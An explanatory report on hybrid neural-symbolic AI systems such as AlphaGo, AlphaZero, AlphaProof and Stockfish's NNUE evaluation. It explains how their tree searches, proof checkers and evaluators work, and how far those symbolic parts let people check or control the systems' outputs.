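# Hybrid neural-symbolic systems from AlphaGo to AlphaProof: what their symbolic parts let people check and control

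## What a hybrid system is, and what checking and controlling it would mean

A hybrid system combines a trained neural network with an explicit, human-specified procedure, and both shape the output. Researchers usually call such systems neuro-symbolic. The best-known ones come from Google DeepMind, the London laboratory whose AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is also a hybrid. The explicit procedure interests people outside games and mathematics because a person can read it and because, in some systems, it can confirm an answer that the network alone would leave in doubt, though how much it can confirm varies greatly between systems.

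### Networks, search, proofs and ratings

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the function and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs come closer to what the trainers want. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour themselves, and they can't read it from the weights as they would from code. In a Go program, a policy network takes a board position and gives each move a probability, with higher probabilities for more promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win.

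Search over moves is much older. A player's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on form a tree. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* puts the tree for Go at about 10^170 positions, too many for any computer to go through. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds only a small part of the tree. In each round the program follows a path down from the current position, preferring moves that have done well so far and moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. It adds a new position at the end of the path, estimates how good that position is, and uses the estimate to update the average for every move along the path. After many thousands of rounds it usually plays the move it has tried most often. The procedure is ordinary code, though most of the numbers it uses come from a network.

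Proof is a different matter from search, because a proof settles a question for every case at once. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses the sum of two even numbers. Trying a few pairs illustrates that the sum is even; the proof is that if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). A formal proof spells out such an argument in a language so exact that a program can check each step. The software for writing and checking these proofs is a proof assistant, and the one that matters most here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean, the claim about even numbers can look like this:

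`theorem even_sum (m n : Nat) (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) : ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c`

A proof follows the statement, and the kernel, a small program inside Lean, accepts or rejects the proof. Suppose the person typing the statement mistakenly wrote `m * n` instead of `m + n`. The product of two even numbers is also even, so the faulty statement is true and has a proof. The kernel would accept that proof, even though it proves nothing about sums. Translating a claim from ordinary language into a proof assistant's language is called formalization, and the kernel does not check whether the translation matches the original claim.

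An Elo rating measures playing strength. The difference d between two players' ratings predicts the higher-rated player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, by the formula 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points predicts about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. The rating averages over the games played, so a program can have a very high rating and still play very badly in positions its opponents never found. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse the rest performs. Ablations are the best evidence of what a component contributes to strength, but they give no evidence about whether it makes the system easier to check.

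### Who does what

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus describes the usual division of labour, in which neural networks handle pattern recognition and classical techniques help with planning and reasoning. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, emeritus at New York University, and a persistent advocate of hybrids. In this report, the learned part of a system is the component whose behaviour comes from its trained weights. The symbolic part is the explicit component, which may be a search procedure, the rules of a game, a set of deduction rules, a proof checker or an evaluator (a program that scores candidate solutions). In some systems the output is also symbolic, a program that people can run and read.

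In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the ways of combining neural and symbolic parts into five classes, which the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restates. In the simplest class, a neural network takes symbols as input and produces symbols as output, as a chatbot without tools does. The class most relevant here is Symbolic[Neuro], in which a symbolic problem solver calls a neural network as a subroutine for pattern recognition. AlphaGo and AlphaZero belong to it because their main program is a tree search that calls the network for guesses. The other three classes are networks with symbolic rules built into their training, networks that turn raw input such as images into symbols for a separate reasoner, and networks that contain a reasoning engine.

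On this reading, most of the systems below are built much like AlphaGo, with an explicit loop around a neural network. They differ much more in their outputs.

| System | Learned part | Symbolic part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Policy and value networks | MCTS; rules of Go | A move |
| AlphaZero (2017) | One network with policy and value outputs | MCTS; rules of Go, chess or shogi | A move |
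| KataGo (2019) | One network with policy, value and score outputs | MCTS; rules of Go | A move |
| MuZero (2019) | Networks for policy, value and the consequences of moves | MCTS; the legal moves in the actual position | A move |
| Stockfish (neural since 2020) | A small network that scores positions | A search that discards lines a good opponent would avoid; rules of chess | A move |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | A language model that proposes extra points and lines | A deduction engine for geometry | A proof in readable steps |
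| AlphaProof (2024) | A network that proposes proof steps and estimates how much remains | Tree search; Lean | A Lean proof |
| FunSearch (2023) | A language model that writes code | An evolutionary loop; an evaluator | A program |
| AlphaDev (2023) | A network that chooses the next instruction | MCTS; tests of correctness and speed | A short low-level program |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Language models that edit code | An evolutionary loop; evaluators supplied by the user | A program |

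Kautz's classes describe how a system's neural and symbolic parts are arranged, but the arrangement is little guide to whether its output can be trusted. AlphaGo and AlphaProof both use a tree search guided by a neural network. AlphaProof's search produces a proof that Lean's kernel accepts or rejects, whereas AlphaGo's produces a move, and there is no comparable program to check whether a move is good.

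The boundaries of the category are also vague. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church" and leave open whether a language model with a Python interpreter counts in the same way as one with a dedicated logic solver. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Marcus has since extended the label to language models plus their harness, the conventional code that runs a model's requests and manages its permissions, tools and memory. The same column cites an academic estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop. Such a system fits the definition of a hybrid given above. Its harness can block an action but cannot check whether an answer is right, so the label alone is a poor guide to what anyone can verify.

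### Checkable and controllable

An output is checkable if someone who does not trust the network can use a stated procedure to establish that the output has a stated property. For example, anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is not prime, regardless of where the factors came from. The pair of factors is a certificate, an object delivered with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. A Lean proof is also a certificate. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a check to establish what it is meant to establish. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the axioms, the machine that runs the check, and the specification, which is the precise statement of what counts as correct (the theorem containing `m + n` in the example above).

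A system is controllable if people can change or limit what it does by editing a part of it, with an effect they can predict. A programmer who deletes castling from the rules that a chess engine searches with can be sure that the engine will never castle. The edit doesn't make the quality of the engine's other moves any easier to check. The programmer also has to play games to find out how much strength the engine loses, especially if its network was trained on games with castling. People can sometimes check a system's output without controlling the system, as when a mathematician checks a Lean proof completely but has no control over which theorems the network behind it will prove next.

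Checking can mean several things, some much harder than others. The easiest is checking one output, such as a proof or the legality of a move. Checking behaviour in general means establishing something about every output the system could produce. Go has about 10^170 positions, so nobody does this for a Go program by trying them all. A thousand wins are evidence that the program is strong, but they don't guarantee that it will win the next game. General checking can be easier when the output is itself a program. If a routine sorts three numbers purely by comparing them, its input can come in only thirteen orderings, including ties, and a tester can run every one.

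Checking the reasons for a choice is a separate task. A search tree records which replies the program examined and how it rated them, which is more than most networks offer, but it doesn't explain why the network gave a position its rating. A complete check of an output can also leave the reasons for it unclear. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof had roughly 17 million lines of Lean, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported, far more than any human can read. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. Lean's kernel has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur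 in another, which shrinks the trusted base further. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, observed two days after the announcement that nobody had drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics.

### The case for hybrids, and the case against

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, as mastering Go "without human knowledge". Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the whole family of programs was "a deeply structured hybrid". DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board, so the system did not have to learn them. They also chose to build in a way of handling the board's rotations and reflections for Go, but not for chess, where the symmetry does not hold. Marcus compared these programs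 with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no built-in rules or tree search, and inferred that the Go programs owed part of their superiority to this structure. His description of the architecture is clearly right, but his inference is weaker because it assumes that the Atari system would have failed at Go. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not reported the result, but he had no evidence, and an ablation would have been the proper test. His argument concerns the source of the programs' strength and has little bearing on whether people can trust them.

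Trust becomes an issue with the mathematical systems. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, argued that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work" and so should be components of larger systems that can. He presented AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as working examples, in which a language model supplies ideas and a formal system checks them. In *AlphaGeometry2*, Marcus attributed the core of the geometry systems' reasoning to a symbolic prover of a kind people have built since the late 1950s.

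Belle and Marcus call neuro-symbolic methods the most promising path for applications that need explainability and trustworthiness. In a Nature feature reprinted in Scientific American, Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, suggested that such methods might suit military or medical decisions, since symbolic AI is transparent to humans and avoids the "black box" problem. The symbolic part of a hybrid is transparent, but the system also contains a neural network, so whether its final answer is transparent too depends on what the symbolic part does with the network's guesses.

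Belle and Marcus write that neuro-symbolic AI is not "a magic solution for trustworthiness" and that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. They also warn that a network may not follow rules imposed only through its training objective. This warning matters for Kautz's classes because a rule learned in training is only a tendency, while a rule in an outer program that still runs when the system produces its answer can block that answer.

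Opponents see the explicit parts as temporary aids. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods that encode human insight, and he told Nature, for the same feature, that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. DeepMind's own game-playing systems give this side some support. AlphaZero dropped the human games that AlphaGo had learned from, and MuZero then replaced the rules inside its search with a learned model. If the explicit parts are there for performance, we should expect designers to remove them once a network does the job better.

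Sutton's argument does not clearly count against AlphaGo, though, because AlphaGo uses search, one of the two general methods his essay recommends, along with learning. The two camps are also partly arguing about different jobs, since a symbolic part can help find an answer or help check one. A better network may remove the need for symbolic help in finding answers but not in checking them. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that outsiders could not tell whether the model had written its proofs in one go, with Lean checking them afterwards, or had worked back and forth with Lean. The difference matters a lot for understanding how the model reasons, but hardly at all for knowing whether a given Lean proof is valid. Marcus added that the success might come from exploiting Lean in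 a "verifiable domain" and not carry over to anything else, which is a fair worry for anyone hoping to use the same kind of check on a medical decision.

### What to ask of a hybrid

The symbolic part of a hybrid often certifies less than its presence suggests, so it is useful to know exactly what that is. The rules in a Go program certify that a move is legal. Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. An evaluator certifies that a program earned a certain score on certain inputs.

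The symbolic part relies on inputs that it does not fully check. Tree search uses the network's estimates largely as given, and averaging thousands of them does not remove an error they share. The specification is another such input. For the 2024 Olympiad, human experts translated the problems into formal language before AlphaProof began. Marcus called this "a kind of cheat on the input", because it meant the system was not autonomous. The translation also matters to anyone checking the results, because an error in it could lead to a valid proof of the wrong problem.

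Hybrid systems also differ in what happens when the network is wrong. In AlphaProof, a bad suggestion wastes time, because Lean rejects the step and the search tries another. In AlphaGo, the search may fail to correct a bad estimate, and the program may then play a move based on it.

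## Tracing a move through tree search: AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo chooses its moves by a rule simple enough to work through on paper. Someone with access to the program can follow every step of a choice except how its neural networks produce their estimates, which strongly affect the choice. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. AlphaGo's policy network narrows the search by directing most of it to the few moves the network rates highly. The program can also stop searching partway through a game and use its value network to estimate the result, which makes the search shallower.

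### How AlphaGo's networks learned

DeepMind's team first trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the human player's move. On positions outside its training data, the network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. The team also trained a cruder rollout policy, which matched the human's move only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large network. AlphaGo uses this faster policy to play games out to the end.

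A copy of the large policy network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The team adjusted the copy's weights to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network at first memorised the results of its training games and predicted poorly on new positions. It had trained on complete human games, in which consecutive positions differ by a single stone but share one result. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The final network judged positions about as accurately as a large batch of games played out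 by the strong policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

### One simulation, in four phases

The search keeps three numbers for every move in its tree. The prior P is the probability that the policy network assigned to the move. The visit count N is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and the value Q is the average of those simulations' evaluations.

A simulation begins with selection, in which the program starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). In the expansion phase, it can add a new position at the edge of the tree, and it runs the policy network once to get priors for the legal moves there. In the evaluation phase, the value network estimates the outcome as v, while the rollout policy plays the game to its end, where the rules of Go determine the winner z. AlphaGo combines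 the two as (1 − λ)v + λz, and it played best with λ = 0.5. In the backup phase, the program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates each Q with the new evaluation. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a move tried only twice can have a high Q by luck.

The network trained on human games gave the search better priors than a stronger copy trained further through self-play. The team thought this was because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas the copy had learned to concentrate on the single best one. The copy therefore gave the search fewer alternatives to examine.

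### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games and used no rollouts. One network replaced the two large ones. It takes the stones on the board, with the recent history of the game, and returns both a set of move probabilities p and a value v. The explicit part kept the rules, the scoring and the search. Its selection rule gives each move a the score

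Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where N(a) is the number of visits to that move, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The square root lets the bonus of a neglected move grow slowly while the search works elsewhere.

The larger change was in training. AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations for each move of its self-play games and turned the visit counts into probabilities, π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ). With the "temperature" τ at 1, a move with a third of the visits gets a probability of one third; as τ approaches 0, the most visited move takes everything. These probabilities are usually better than the network's own, so the team trained the network to reproduce them, along with the result of the game, by minimising

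l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

In this formula, z is the game's result for the player to move, θ is the network's weights, and the last term, with its constant k, discourages very large weights. The improved network then guides the next searches, whose visit counts become new targets. The search therefore helps determine the weights as well as the finished program's moves.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the full evaluation. AlphaZero dropped the use of Go's rotations and reflections, the separate tuning of the search for each game, and the test that each new network had to pass before it could generate training games. Because chess and shogi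 allow draws, the value became an expected result between −1 and +1. The search still used the exact rules to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it.

### A position with three moves

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so that √N is 4.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
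| A | 0.5 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 4 / 10 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.2 × 4 / 3 = 0.27 | 0.27 |

The next simulation goes through B. Suppose it finds a strong reply by the opponent, and the network values the new position at −0.6 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B's average falls from 0.30 to (5 × 0.30 − 0.6) / 6 = 0.15. Its bonus is now 0.3 × 4.12 / 7, or 0.18, so its score is 0.33, while A's has risen to 0.41. The eighteenth simulation therefore goes through A.

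If the search stopped there, the visits would be 10, 6 and 2, and the program would play A. For training, the visits become the target probabilities 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The network had proposed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the policy term of the loss is 0.965; it would be 0.937 if the network matched the targets exactly. Training raises the network's probability for A and lowers it for C, based on 18 evaluations by the network itself, and only the final result z comes from outside the network.

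### How a low prior hides a good move

If the network gives a fourth move, D, a prior of 0.001, then after 1,600 simulations of other moves, D's bonus is 0.001 × 40 / 1 = 0.04. An untried move starts with an average value of 0, which stands for an even game, so D's score is also 0.04. If the best move so far averages 0.3, that is too low for the search to select D. D's score would reach 0.3 after about 90,000 simulations, or about nine million if its prior were 0.0001.

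The selection rule is more likely to try improbable moves when the player to move seems to be losing. The moves already tried then average below 0, so untried moves, which start at 0, look better. But the search tries them in order of their priors, so the least likely come last, and positions deep in the tree get few simulations. In a position with only 100 visits, the square root of the visit count, which scales the exploration bonus, is just 10.

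Silver and colleagues noted in the AlphaGo paper that MCTS converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. Those waiting times show that this guarantee means little for a search of a few thousand or a few million simulations.

Training can make the problem worse, because a move with no visits gets a target probability of zero, which lowers its prior further. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors for the current position during self-play. Each prior becomes 75% network output and 25% noise. In most searches the noise barely changes D's prior. But if the noise value for D is 0.1, the prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.026, and the bonus after 1,600 simulations without a visit would be about 1, enough for the search to examine D. Over millions of games this finds many moves to which the network had given very low priors, but it can still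 miss any particular move, and it applies only to the position from which a search starts.

Conventional chess programs use minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best move and carries a single evaluation up to the top of the tree. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preliminary report on AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argued that minimax passes a neural network's largest "spurious approximation errors" up the tree, while averaging lets them cancel. Errors that point in different directions do cancel, but an error shared by a whole family of similar positions does not. An average also reacts slowly to a correct discovery. Suppose a move has 90 visits averaging +0.4, then 10 more to a newly found reply that loses outright, at −1. Its average is still +0.26, though a minimax search would already give −1.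 Further simulations will concentrate on the losing reply and lower the average, if there is time.

### How much of the strength comes from the search

AlphaGo's neural networks and tree search were much stronger together than either was alone. The self-play policy network, choosing moves without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The network alone therefore played about as well as the best search programs that lacked such a network. The full system, which combined the two, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, and 99% against Pachi when those opponents began with four free moves.

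The team also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts of the evaluation removed. A version that used only the value network outperformed every other Go program, and the version that combined the value network with rollouts won at least 95% of its games against the other variants. The rollouts added something that the value network lacked, even though a far weaker player produced them.

AlphaGo Zero gives the clearest comparison of play with and without search. In a tournament at five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 Elo and the same network without search at 3,055. The earlier AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used search and was rated 3,144, only slightly above the network alone. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points predicts about five points for the weaker player in a million games. No match could confirm that figure, but search clearly made the program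 much stronger. If anything, the comparison understates what search contributed, since the network had spent 40 days learning from search results.

After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, under the same match conditions. The 40-day version beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11, and Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. The team trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it, so matching human moves was a poor measure of playing strength.

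The margins in chess were smaller. In its first match against Stockfish, 100 games at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues then played 1,000 games under championship-style time limits, and AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. The conditions differed, but the six losses are a reason not to read much into 100 games without one. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against the shogi program Elmo. In Go, it won 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero that used the three-day network design and was retrained for as many steps as AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

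AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The priors make its search this selective by steering it away from thousands of bad moves, but they can also cause it to miss a good one.

### What a reviewer can read from the tree

For a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues reported AlphaGo's priors, the value network's rating of each resulting position, the separate averages from the value network and the rollouts, and the share of simulations that went to each move. They also showed the principal variation, which is the most visited line of play. Fan Hui replied with a different move from the one in that line, but said in his commentary afterwards that he preferred the move AlphaGo had predicted. An expert therefore checked one of AlphaGo's predictions, though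 only on a single position that the developers chose.

A search tree can also show a change of preference. For AlphaZero's thirtieth move in a game against Stockfish, the team printed summaries of the tree after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. The search seriously considered pushing one pawn to c6 but eventually chose to push another to d5. A reviewer can see how the estimates changed and whether the decision was close or settled early. If the move later turns out badly, the reviewer can use the same tree to check whether the search missed the refutation or saw it and misjudged it.

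Nobody reads the whole tree, though. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports that the system searches tens of thousands of moves per decision, compared with hundreds for a human grandmaster and tens of millions for a conventional engine. The printed summaries showed the ten most visited positions. Summarizing by visits is natural, but it leaves out the moves that the search did not visit because of their low prior.

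A search tree would prove that a move wins if every branch ended in a won game and the tree covered every legal reply at each of the opponent's turns. The rules alone could then confirm the win. Some endgame positions come close to this, but in the middle of a game even the complete tree has branches that stop at positions whose values come from a network, and nothing in the search tests those values. A reviewer can rerun the search to confirm that the program followed its own rule, which helps if anyone suspects a bug or tampering, but the rerun relies on the same network's values.

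AlphaGo's rollouts gave a reviewer slightly more to check. Each rollout ended in a position that the rules could score, so the tree held two estimates of every move, made in different ways, and a reviewer could look harder at moves where they differed widely. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts and was much stronger, but its tree has only one estimate of each move.

### Move 78

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, over five games in Seoul in March 2016 and won 4–1. Lee won the fourth game, with AlphaGo playing black. At move 78 he wedged a white stone between black stones near the centre of the board. AlphaGo answered badly, its position collapsed over the following moves, and it resigned after move 180.

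DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. The move was like move D above, but one step down the tree. When AlphaGo was choosing move 77, its policy would have directed the search to spend almost no time on Lee's best reply. The search can still find a move with a low prior. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which professionals at first took for a mistake and later admired, had a similar prior, and the search found it.

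The prior explains why the move came as a surprise, but not what happened next. Once Lee had played the move, its prior no longer mattered because AlphaGo's search for a reply started from the resulting position. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that the mistake was move 79, when the value network's output was around 70% for AlphaGo, and that the output collapsed only at about move 87. He added that when he said AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, he meant only the output of that network.

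At move 79, AlphaGo's figures showed a comfortable lead, a preferred move and an expected line, and nothing in them would have prompted an observer to object. A reviewer who distrusts a tree has one good tool, which is to play the neglected move and search again from there, so that every simulation goes into it. Lee's move made AlphaGo do this in a real game with its full hardware running, yet its estimate stayed wrong for about eight more moves. Lee's further play exposed the error, and researchers later made a method of this by training programs to find positions that the Go program KataGo misjudges.

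## Checking a chess engine: Stockfish and its neural evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop in public, was far stronger than any human before it had a neural network. Until 2020, a programmer could read all of it, including the search and the numbers it used to evaluate positions. A network has since replaced the evaluation code, while the search remains explicit, so Stockfish's history shows what a program gains and loses when a learned part replaces readable code.

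### Alpha-beta search

Stockfish searches with minimax, whereas AlphaGo's tree search averages its evaluations. Alpha-beta pruning lets Stockfish skip moves that can't affect the result. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead after the best reply, and then finds a reply to move B that leaves it a full pawn behind. B can't be worth more than −1, so the engine drops it without examining the opponent's other replies. It still chooses the same move as a full search. With 30 legal moves in every position and a depth of eight moves, counting each player's moves separately, a full search evaluates 30^8 positions, about 656 billion. Alpha-beta needs about 1.6 million if it always tries the best move first.

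An evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. In plain alpha-beta, a move's score is the score of one position, at the end of the best line for both sides, and a reviewer can set up that position and examine it. AlphaZero averages scores, so a reviewer cannot trace a move's score to a single position. But one badly misjudged position can decide Stockfish's move, which is why Silver and colleagues preferred averaging. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) describes how Stockfish also discards some moves that look bad and searches others less deeply. These shortcuts let it look much further ahead, but they lack alpha-beta's guarantee and can hide a good move.

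### The evaluation people could read

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation computed a score from chess concepts that experts had put into the code, such as material, piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A programmer who thought it overrated a pair of bishops could find that bonus, lower it, and know how the score would change in positions with two bishops. The effect on play was much harder to predict, because a small change in one term can change which of two lines the engine chooses anywhere in a tree of millions of positions. Developers had to play test games to find out whether an edit helped. A reader of the code could see that a position scored well because the king was safe, but couldn't tell from this whether the position was won.

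This approach was still improving when the project gave it up. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020 with no network, was 50 Elo stronger than its predecessor and 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. In 2017 Silver and colleagues observed that alpha-beta programs with neural networks couldn't compete with those using faster hand-written evaluations. A network that took a thousand times longer to run would leave the search too shallow.

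### A small network from shogi

The fast network came from shogi. The strongest shogi programs then judged a position by adding up weights for the relations among groups of three pieces. Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, objected that such a sum can't account for an arrangement of pieces that is an advantage in one situation and useless in another. A neural network can, but the usual kind needed graphics processors. Nasu's alternative, NNUE (an efficiently updatable neural network), runs on an ordinary processor. Nasu chose its size so that the program would search about as many positions per second as before. *EUNN*, written for that year's World Computer Shogi Championship, gave no experimental results and referred readers to the tournament.

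According to *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a page from the leading shogi engine YaneuraOu, shogi programmers had borrowed ideas from Stockfish for about five years and had almost nothing to offer in return. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer known as Nodchip, added an NNUE evaluation to Stockfish 10.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* describes the network's inputs in the first chess version. Each input represents a combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square, such as "white king on e1, white pawn on e2". The input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 if not. There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and ten kinds of other piece (five in each colour). With one spare input per king square, left over from shogi, that makes 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs. The network has one such set for White's king and one for Black's. A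 chessboard never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs in each set are 1.

Every input has 256 weights. For each king, the engine adds the weights of the active inputs to 256 constants, giving 256 totals called the accumulator. It joins the two accumulators, starting with that of the player whose turn it is, and limits each of the 512 numbers to a range from 0 to 127. Two layers of 32 units and a single output then turn these numbers into a score. The first step uses the same 256 × 41,024 = 10,502,144 weights for both kings, and the later steps have 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 weights in total.

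The engine almost never computes the large first step from scratch. If a white pawn moves from e2 to e4 while White's king stands on e1, the input for a pawn on e2 switches off, the input for a pawn on e4 switches on, and no other input in that king's set changes. The engine subtracts the 256 weights of the old input and adds the 256 weights of the new one. This takes 2 × 256 = 512 additions, compared with about 30 × 256 = 7,680 for a full sum. Updating the other king's set takes the same number, so the total is 1,024 additions instead of about 15,360. A capture switches off one more input, so it takes 768 additions per side.

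A king move takes more computation because the king's square is part of every input in its own set. The engine has to rebuild that set's accumulator, though it can leave the other one unchanged. It runs the later layers in full for every evaluation, but they are small, and the processor can handle many of their 8-bit numbers at once.

Even so, the network was slower than the code it replaced. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second with the network.

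### From merger to Stockfish 19

The project merged the network into Stockfish on 6 August 2020 and published its test results in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The network made the engine slower, but its better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. In 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, for a score of 63.0%, or a gain of 92.8 Elo with a margin of error of 2.1. With twice the time and eight processor threads per engine, the gain was 89.5 Elo.

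Stockfish 12 followed on 2 September. Against Stockfish 11 it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported an estimated gain of 130 Elo. At first Stockfish kept both evaluations and used the faster hand-written one when one side had much more material. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that reproduces part of the project's documentation, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo below the network, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 81% of the points. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation from the code in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it.

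Stockfish has continued to improve. Version 16 (June 2023) gained up to 50 Elo over version 15, version 17 (September 2024) up to 46 over version 16, version 18 (January 2026) up to 46 over version 17, and version 19 (5 September 2026) up to 44 over version 18.

The network has also grown. In a later source file, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, the first step produces 3,072 totals, up from 256 in the original. Version 18 added inputs for threats between pieces, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. People still choose which chess concepts the network receives as inputs, but training sets how much each input counts.

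Stockfish's first networks learned from the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. For Stockfish 19, the project used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's misjudgements can therefore pass into Stockfish's weights, and nobody could find them by reading the weights.

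### How the project accepts a change

Stockfish's developers test a proposed change by having volunteers' computers play the new version against the current one. The testing system, Fishtest, uses a sequential test, which has no fixed number of games. The developers choose two values for the gain, for example 0 and 2 points on a version of the Elo scale that allows for how much results vary. As games finish, Fishtest computes the log-likelihood ratio

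LLR = ln( probability of these results if the gain is 2 / probability of these results if the gain is 0 )

The change passes when the log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. The threshold is ln(0.95 / 0.05), which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at about 5% if the true gain equals either of the two values being tested.

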